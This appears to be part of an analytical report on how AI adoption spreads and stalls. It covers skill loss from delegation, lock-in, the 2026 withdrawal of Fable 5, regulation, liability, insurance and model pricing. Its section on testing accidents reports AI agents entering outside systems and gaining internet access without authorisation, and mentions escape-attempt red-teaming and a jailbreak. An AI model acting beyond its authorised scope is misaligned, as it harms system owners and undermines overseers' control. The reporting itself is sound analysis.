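Suppose two technologies compete, and each firm values the one it prefers at 10 and the other at 8, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter. A firm abandons its preference once the other technology leads by more than 20 firms. If firms that prefer one technology and firms that prefer the other arrive in random order, the lead shifts back and forth until one technology is 21 firms ahead, and every later firm chooses that one. This takes 441 firms on average. Each technology has an even chance of winning at the start, but a head start of ten firms raises its chance to 74%.

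The winner can also be the worse choice in the long run. Suppose all firms value A at 10 plus 0.1 per adopter, and B at 6 plus 0.3 per adopter. The first firm chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and each later firm chooses A too. After 100 firms, A is worth 20 to each of them, but B would have been worth 36 if they had all chosen it.

Economists disagree about how often this happens. In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis examined the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found only weak evidence that a rival layout was faster. Firms in Arthur's model also do not look ahead. In practice, the owner of a better technology can offer discounts to early customers until it catches up. OpenAI's free period for dots is a discount of this kind, whichever product is better.

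For AI models, *r* is probably smaller than for a social network or a telephone system. A bank gains little when a law firm chooses the same model. It does benefit from add-ons and from job applicants who already know the product, but open standards can spread these gains across providers. For example, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools and data, also works with OpenAI's and Google's models. It could thus be very hard for an economy to do without AI, even if most firms could change providers fairly easily.

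### Skill and reliance as linked variables

Firms can buy new software faster than they can restore skills. If people lose the ability to do a task, *s* falls and *T* rises, because the firm has to train or hire someone before it can manage without AI. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models mathematically how one person who does many similar tasks could lose skill this way.

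The person has a skill *θ* between 0 and 1 and delegates a share *p* of the tasks to an AI whose own skill is *θ*ₐ. Both change over time:

d*θ*/d*t* = *θ*(1 − *θ*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − *Δpθ*]

d*p*/d*t* = *κp*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θ*ₐ)²]

In the first equation, the person learns from the tasks they do themselves and forgets through those they delegate, and *Δ* sets how strongly they forget. The second equation compares the person's loss with the AI's, where loss is the squared distance from perfect work. The person delegates more when the AI's loss is smaller and less when it is larger, and *κ* sets how fast the person adjusts delegation. The factors in front of the brackets keep both variables between 0 and 1.

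If *p* never changed, skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. With *Δ* = 2, for example, someone who always delegated 20% of tasks would end at a skill of 0.67. But when reliance responds to results, there are two stable outcomes, in which the person either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing or loses the skill and delegates everything. Less skill makes the AI look better by comparison, which leads to more delegation and less practice.

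Small differences at the start can therefore decide the outcome. For two people whose skill matches the AI's at 0.5, with *Δ* = 2, the threshold is delegating one-third of tasks. If one delegates 30% and the other 40%, the first eventually masters the work and the second loses the skill.

A better AI moves the dividing line so that more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome. The table shows results for a worker who starts with a skill of 0.6 and delegates 20% of tasks, using Huang and Vishnoi's default values for *Δ* (2) and *κ* (3).

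| | AI with skill 0.5 | AI with skill 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when the worker does a task | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Loss when the AI does it | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| What the worker does at first | Delegates less | Delegates more |
| Where the worker ends up | Full skill, no delegation | No skill, full delegation |

With the better AI, the worker's skill still rises slightly at first, because they do most tasks themselves. It begins to fall once they delegate about a quarter of their tasks.

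This is hard to see from the worker's output, which can be at its best when the worker is most dependent on the AI. When the AI does everything, the average loss is 0.04, down from the worker's original 0.16. Removing the AI then raises the loss to 1, the highest possible.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually does worse with it than they would have done without it. This result optimistically assumes that people who practise without AI keep improving until they are perfect, and so overtake it. If the worker in the table would never have got beyond a skill level of 0.7 (a loss of 0.09), the AI would improve the work for as long as it stayed available, even though the worker lost the skill. The low-skill outcome is also less extreme if people learn by studying what the AI produces, because they then keep some skill.

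In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) use similar equations, add social pressure to delegate, and also find two stable outcomes. In their simulations, human skill collapses when AI reaches about 85% of expert performance, and requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI prevents much of the loss. For each of four fields, they chose the rate of forgetting to match a single observed decline, so these matches cannot confirm the equations. They also fitted the equations to 102 national mathematics results from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, but many other things changed in schools while internet use grew.

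### When everyone else has stopped checking

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person can become dependent on AI with no one else involved. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers many people who each decide how much to delegate to AI and how much to check. Users keep a habit as long as enough of the AI's output satisfies them, and change it when they see too many errors. These individually reasonable habits can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone skips checks even though they would all be better off if everyone checked.

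Suppose ten analysts draw on one another's reports. Checking a report takes its author three hours and saves each of the ten, including the author, one hour of dealing with errors. An author who checks loses two hours overall, so nobody does. If all ten checked, each would spend three hours and save ten.

One analyst who goes back to careful work does all the extra work and still has to use nine unchecked reports. According to Hila, the group stays as it is because nobody gains by changing alone, even if everyone can still do the checks. Mandatory practice would help the worker in the previous example but would not fix this. Hila instead suggests communication and institutional rules that commit everyone at once.

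These papers identify ways dependence could form, but they do not measure how often it does. Huang and Vishnoi say their model is qualitative and not a calibrated description of human behaviour, and Hila's argument is theoretical. Researchers could test Huang and Vishnoi's model by giving people occasional tasks without AI over a year or more and checking whether those who start on either side of its predicted dividing line diverge.

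### Evidence on lost skill

The most cited measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In 2023, Cesare Hassan and colleagues combined the results of 21 randomised trials of this software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44% of patients when they used it and in 36% when they did not.

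"Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy" (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it in some colonoscopies but not in others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

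If the software caused the whole decline, then in about one of every 17 patients examined without it, doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found. But this was an observational study, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI.

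The detection rate with AI is another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that used it, also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. Based on the randomised trials, one would expect a higher figure. Either the software worked unusually badly in these centres, or something else, such as the mix of patients, lowered detection in both groups.

Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised for years. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the software's marker and looked less actively when it was absent. That would harm patients just as much while it lasted, but doctors could correct it far sooner than they could regain a lost skill. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors, rather than patients, to several months with or without AI, then test both groups without it at the end of that period and again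 some weeks later.

Randomised experiments on learning have produced clearer results. Park and colleagues cite one in which school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the deficit. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The people in these experiments failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one, but the effect on a firm may eventually be the same. If its experts retire and their successors learned the job with AI, the firm may have nobody left who can do the work without it.

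### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government's action against Anthropic suddenly made two leading AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unavailable three days after their release.

| Date and US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials that his researchers have found a jailbreak |
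| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take the models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter imposing export controls |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

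In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstruct the calls between Amazon and the government. The time of the phone call to Anthropic comes from an unnamed source at the company, cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Customers lost Fable 5 about nine hours after the phone call and more than four and a half hours after the letter. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute, and the last reply came shortly before 10 p.m. Many accounts report that the models went offline within 90 minutes, but that was the deadline set in the call, and Anthropic did not meet it. Customers still had almost no time to prepare, because Anthropic did not announce the order until that evening.

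According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered only foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, wherever they were. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). All its other models stayed available, and Willison's test ended with an error message instructing him to use Opus 4.8 instead.

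When Fable 5 returned after about 18 days, Anthropic had added a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A customer who had built a process on the earlier version could not assume that the process would run unchanged on the new one.

Commentators claimed much more disruption than anyone documented. NDTV wrote of thousands of businesses and countless workflows. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, told Business Standard that teams had lost access overnight and that "one foreign government's decision had become their outage". Teams did lose access, but neither article names a firm that missed a deadline, lost a customer or spent a known amount on a replacement. Several of the people quoted also have a commercial interest in arguing that India needs its own technology. Pratyush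 Kumar, for example, co-founded Sarvam, which develops Indian AI models. The research firm Gartner judged that the immediate impact on organisations was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only a short time.

The formula at the start of the section shows why this was a weak test of deep dependence. Customers hadn't had time to lose skills or reorganise departments around Fable 5, so *F* was close to zero for most of them. Opus 4.8 was available through the same account and software, and many customers had used it or a similar model the week before, so *s* was close to *v*. If Fable 5 was worth $1,000 a day to a firm and Opus 4.8 was worth $900, an 18-day interruption cost the firm about $1,800. If the firm had depended on Anthropic for years and lost every model at once, all the terms would have been larger.

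The episode is better evidence about the provider's side. One letter ended access worldwide on the same day, and customers could do nothing to delay it. The episode also suggests that some users move easily. In July, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was gaining users because Anthropic's subscribers did not know how long their plans would include Fable. This is one observer's impression, but strong lock-in to a provider would produce the opposite.

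### The Pentagon's order to phase out Claude

The US Department of Defense had used Claude for longer. In November 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon and the software company Palantir that brought the model to American defence and intelligence agencies. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time an administration had done so to an American business.

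President Trump allowed the Pentagon up to six months for the phase-out, so officials expected to need the supplier for months even though they considered it a security risk. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost Fable 5 in an evening. The six months are only weak evidence of how dependent the department was, because officials may have chosen a round number and large organisations take a long time to replace almost any supplier. Measuring the dependence would require knowing what the replacement cost and which work slowed down or stopped.

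The label also affected companies that had no part in the dispute. Defence contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts but could still use it for other customers. A contractor with both kinds of work had to keep two sets of AI tools apart or give up Claude altogether, and many would find it simpler to give it up.

The removal was incomplete. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and was still suing the Pentagon at the beginning of July, when Ghaffary and Eastland reported the end of the other dispute in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The government as a whole still kept a relationship with the company, and public-sector security teams later gained access to Mythos 5.2.

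### Reliance on a few providers

A firm may be able to replace its AI provider when no other firm needs to, but the same plan can fail if everyone tries it at once. Suppose three companies provide all of an economy's AI, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each normally uses 80% of its computing capacity. If the largest fails, the other two have enough spare capacity for only a quarter of its customers. Most of the rest would be without a service even if every firm had a sensible backup contract. Shortages of computing power have already held back dots in ordinary conditions, so it is realistic to assume little spare capacity.

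Concentration also means that many firms share the same model's flaws. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this risk "monoculture" in *Position*. They also warn of cascading failures among agents, like those among trading algorithms in 2010, but do not estimate how likely either risk is.

A firm can protect itself against a provider's withdrawal by keeping an open-weight model on its own computers. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, told Business Standard that Indian organisations should adopt smaller open models, including Chinese ones, even if they take more effort to deploy. A firm that does this also has to pay for the hardware and test the model regularly, and it may get weaker results. The backup replaces the supplier but does not restore the skills of staff who have stopped doing the work themselves.

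Financial regulators have begun to supervise technology companies that many banks rely on. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, authorities can designate a supplier as critical and inspect it directly. Their first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The UK has had similar powers since the start of 2025. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the government for designating no suppliers and asked it to designate the main AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

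Supervising cloud companies covers part of the problem, because many banks use AI models through them. An inspector can check, for example, whether Amazon's data centres would survive a power cut. But when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the model also disappeared from the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. A bank that had spread its systems across all three to be safe would have lost the model on all of them the same evening.

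## What halts or reverses expansion

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its customers could still use Opus 4.8 for most of the same work. Other obstacles to expansion can end a use of AI altogether, but often they only move it to another model, firm or country. If a measure drives 100 firms away from a system and 70 of them switch to a rival, the number of firms using AI falls by only 30.

### Accidents during testing

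In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test got into the systems of Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services that OpenAI did not name. This prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases, and on 30 July it reported three in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute's testing. The Claude models in these cases ran without the cyber safeguards that the public versions have, because the testers wanted to measure their full hacking skill. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have.

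Both companies then paused parts of their development. Several pauses covered reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success.

| Company | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks, by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Went ahead from 28 August |
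| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models, from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models, both internal and external | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Mostly resumed by 31 August, with some environments still paused |

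The pauses were short, but some of the burdens they created have continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. Outsiders have confirmed little of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the company's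 repairs.

There is little sign that the accidents slowed commercial use. OpenAI kept working on customer products during the August pause, launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and introduced dots on 29 September, nine days into the second pause. Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). It had grown 145% in the second quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The slowdown is weak evidence that the accidents drove customers away, because lower prices, stronger competition and the withdrawal of Fable 5 could each explain part of it.

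OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra affected customers most directly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". In a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident and described in *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra model never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases. Customers lost nearly two months of improvements but could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

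Anthropic seems to have disrupted its product work more in the spring, before it knew of the incidents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

After the Cruise accident, California could suspend the company's permits. OpenAI and Anthropic needed no comparable permit for their tests, so they largely decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume. A serious accident involving a customer's agent could lead to a stronger response. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that a major incident at any leading developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" for the whole industry.

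### Laws that require human oversight

The European Union's AI Act limits how firms may use AI in areas it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit and education. Developers must design AI for these areas so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Firms that use it must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

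These duties do not apply yet. The EU has moved the start date for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards firms need in order to comply were late. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a firm that installs a hiring system in 2027 may face fewer duties than one that waits until 2028. By then, the first firm's staff may also depend on the system.

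In the United States, states have restricted AI's role in particular decisions. In California, employers can use AI to help assess workers, but a person has to make any decision to fire them. How much this protects workers depends on how carefully that person reviews the AI's recommendation. If managers review recommendations as inattentively as Anthropic's testers reviewed permission prompts, they will sign off on firings without exercising much judgement.

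Professional licensing can hold an AI system at one level of authority for years, because some services legally require a qualified person. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. A state can also relax such limits, which can allow a large change at once. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval, after doctors have checked the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

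### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

A firm has more reason to limit an AI system if it has to pay for the system's mistakes. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrote that he could buy a normal ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay, arguing that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him.

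In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The sum was trivial for an airline, and the decision does not bind other courts. But if other courts followed the same reasoning, a firm that chose to use a chatbot would be liable for its misleading answers, and that firm is best placed to restrict what the chatbot can tell customers.

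The supplier may be liable too. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants, alleging that it discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, meaning on their behalf. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join an age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

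The EU has also widened suppliers' liability. A revised directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation from the maker when a defect causes injury, property damage or data loss. A firm whose AI agent pays the wrong company cannot use these rules to recover the money, because they cover only harm to individuals and exclude purely financial losses.

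The Air Canada case concerned a chatbot's answer, and the Workday case concerned a screening tool. It is less clear who pays when an agent buys something or changes a customer's records. Anthropic acknowledges this uncertainty in its prospectus, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company has also taken on some of this risk by giving indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, without an upper limit. Such promises make customers more willing to adopt a system, so expansion can speed up when the supplier agrees to bear the liability.

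### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers can slow adoption by refusing to cover AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. The filings show that insurers want the option of excluding AI, but not how many policies sold exclude it or how many firms have lost cover. An insurer that files the same wording in every state may also be counted many times.

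Insurers also sell policies designed for AI, but these can have gaps too. Some cover only a named model doing a declared job, so a customer could lose cover when the developer replaces the model. Others exclude systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most language models.

When insurers exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, they mostly deter firms that are already cautious. Suppose an agent saves a firm $50,000 a year but has a 1% annual chance of causing $10 million of harm, an expected loss of $100,000. A firm worth only $2 million can lose no more than that before going bankrupt, so its own expected loss is $20,000. Using the agent without insurance gains the firm an average of $30,000 a year, while society as a whole loses $50,000. If a law or customer required full insurance, the firm would stop using the agent because the premium would exceed the savings.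 Without such a requirement, the firm may keep using the agent despite the exclusion, and victims may not be fully compensated.

The exclusions may also be temporary. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares them with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded cyberattacks from ordinary policies and later sold separate cover for them. But Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to insure a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers can spread the cost of many separate accidents more easily than the cost of one flaw that affects thousands of customers on the same day.

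### The price of the best models

The most capable model available can still be too expensive for most work. By August 2026, Fable 5 had levelled off at about 11% of what companies spent on Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), which used data from the payments company Ramp. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Anthropic's Opus 5 performed nearly as well at half the price.

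Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* breaks down Fable's first month back on sale in more detail. Fable made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models, which implies that a Fable token cost about twice the average for Anthropic's other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, made up 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on its models. Ramp expects Fable's share to be even lower among American businesses, because the firms in this sample were more technical than those in its usual sample.

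Firms can have good reason to use the best model only for their hardest work. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per task, the best model costs $2, and each failure costs $20.

| Type of task | Success rate, cheap model | Success rate, best model | Total cost per task, cheap model | Total cost per task, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 97% | 98% | $1.60 | $2.40 |
| Hard | 60% | 80% | $9.00 | $6.00 |

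The best model outperforms the cheap one on both routine and hard tasks, but it is worth its price only on the hard ones. A firm with 900 routine tasks and 100 hard ones would spend about 18% of its model budget on the best model. Improving that model further on routine tasks would hardly change this share, because the cheap model already completes nearly all of them.

By September the move to cheaper models had spread. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that the leading models' share of tokens had fallen from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, though still higher than at the start of July. Some companies had set a cheaper model as the default for all staff. Among the top 1% of spenders, typical monthly spend per employee fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp warns that this group is small and volatile, and that many engineers take holidays in August.

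Lower spending is weak evidence of lower use, because prices also fell. The average price businesses paid per million tokens dropped from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, so a business would have to buy 69% more tokens to spend the same amount. Meanwhile, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose slightly, to 43.8%. In 24 Kanal's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, Google DeepMind economist Alex Imas argues that Anthropic cares about spending on all its models, and that one of them, Fable, complements the others.

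The evidence on how much work has moved to open-weight models is mixed. Ramp found that only 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI used platforms offering such models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Both findings may be right, because a few technical firms can generate a lot of traffic. They suggest that high prices lead businesses to move some work from the leading developers to open models, rather than to stop using AI for it.

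### Shortages of chips and power

Developers also need enough computing power to serve their customers. A shortage delayed wider access to dots and kept Fable 5 out of some subscriptions. Anthropic warns that it competes for computing power with larger companies that own data centres and design chips, and that most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. Electricity can limit expansion more than the supply of chips does. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

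These shortages restrict the whole supply of AI, so a customer who switches provider may run into the same limit. Developers respond by raising prices, capping use or favouring smaller models, which slows expansion but rarely reverses it. Their attempts to end the shortage also push them to expand. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company needs many more customers, or much heavier use, to pay for the capacity.

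### Unions, public opinion and firms that brought people back

Workers can sometimes negotiate limits before an employer adopts a system. The contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike stops studios from requiring writers to use AI, or from treating AI-generated text as source material in a way that reduces a writer's pay or credit. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went further in a six-year contract they ratified in February 2025, which bars fully automated equipment. Both contracts bind only the employers they cover, so a film company outside the agreement can use AI more freely, and a shipper can send cargo through a more automated port.

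A union can also expose a mistaken estimate. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it claimed had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, pointing out that calls were increasing and that managers were answering phones. In August the bank admitted that its assessment had been wrong, apologised and let the workers keep their jobs, but it did not give up on AI.

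Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that changed course. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The new programme started as a small pilot, and much of Klarna's customer service had previously come from outside contractors, so the term "rehiring", which many accounts use, is imprecise. The AI's share of the work continued to grow, and in November 2025 Klarna put it at the equivalent of 853 agents.

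Public opinion has done less to slow use. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Use rose over the same years, because people can dislike the trend and still find a particular product helpful. Opposition has more effect where a local authority can refuse permission. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks such disputes, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American data centre projects between late March and June 2025. Some of these projects may still go ahead, perhaps in another county.

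### Stopping a use or moving it

Whether a brake stops a use or moves it depends largely on whether it applies to a system or to a task.

| Brake | What it applies to | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's pause | Its own models | Use a rival's model or an older one |
| A high price | One model | Use a cheaper model |
| A union contract | Certain employers | Send the work to another employer |
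| A shortage of chips or power | Most AI services | Use smaller models or wait |
| Liability | The firm using AI, and sometimes its supplier | Run the system through a company with few assets |
| A legal duty of human oversight | A type of decision | Have a person approve without checking |

A firm can avoid a pause or a high price by changing models, but under the reasoning in the Air Canada case, it is responsible for its chatbot's promises whichever model produces them. The EU's oversight duties will also cover open-weight models in high-risk uses. These duties can apply to developers and firms outside the EU if people in the EU use a system's output, so moving the servers abroad is not enough to avoid them.

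Even a rule that restricts AI use for a specific task can miss uses that don't involve a company or professional. Illinois can fine a company that sells AI therapy, but a resident can still describe a mental health problem to a general chatbot or to an open-weight model on a home computer.

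## How fast expansion should go

Many of the limits on AI came only after an accident, a lawsuit or a complaint. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge explained why it is hard to act sooner. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee most of its harms. By the time the harms are plain, firms and households rely on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to give up language models once they are widely used, even if the models prove to harm learning.

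Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should keep as many options open as possible in case AI transforms the economy.

Slower expansion gives people more time to notice harm before they depend on a system. But if a harm appears only when many people use the system, slower expansion also delays its discovery. Economists who have modelled this choice reach different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of harm and whether people can still stop using the system once they do.

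### A pilot in two periods

Suppose full use of a new technology is worth $10 million in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the technology is harmful and full use would do a one-time $150 million of damage. People could use it fully from the start, or they could begin with a pilot at one-tenth of full scale. The pilot would bring a tenth of the gain and a tenth of any damage. They would then move to full use if no harm appeared and abandon the technology if it did.

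| Plan ($ millions) | Technology is safe (90%) | Technology is harmful (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | 20 | −130 | 5 |
| Pilot first, and the pilot reveals any harm | 11 | −14 | 8.5 |
| Pilot first, but harm appears only at full scale | 11 | −139 | −4 |

A pilot is the best plan if it can reveal the harm, but it doesn't help if the harm appears only at full scale. In that case, the pilot looks fine whether or not the technology is safe. People then move to full use having learned nothing, with only one period left to benefit from the technology.

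Most pilots fall somewhere in between. Let *q* be the chance that the pilot reveals the harm if the technology is harmful, and suppose that the full damage follows in the second period if it does not. The average value of the pilot plan, in millions of dollars, is then

−4 + 12.5*q*.

This exceeds the $5 million from full use at once only if *q* is above 72%.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The better the technology has become by then, the more damage it does. Some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back to the old one.

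People in this model learn about the risk by waiting, and they learn equally fast however many sectors use the technology. Let *μ* be the chance that a disaster is coming and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. After *t* years without a disaster, the odds of one, *μ*/(1 − *μ*), are multiplied by e^(−*λt*). If the chance starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, the chance falls to 8.4% after 20 years without one and 3.3% after 40.

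A sector should adopt the technology once

this year's gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × the loss from being unable to stop,

where *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The gain grows as the technology improves, while *μ* falls, so every sector adopts eventually. Those with the least potential for harm go first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once a disaster has become unlikely.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, and *η* is one-half. Full adoption takes about 40 years. By their formula, no sector adopts the new technology for the first 18 years, and only half have adopted it by year 35. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, the first sectors adopt it after about nine years, but the last do so only after almost 60. Faster growth delays full adoption because it makes a disaster more damaging.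 It also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of that benefit.

These long waits depend heavily on the assumed numbers. If a disaster would arrive after two years on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption in about 12 years. The example also assumes that both technologies start at equal quality, so waiting forgoes almost no benefit at first, but some users already gain from AI. And if the damage in a sector is smaller than what the new technology produces there, adoption should be faster when growth is faster.

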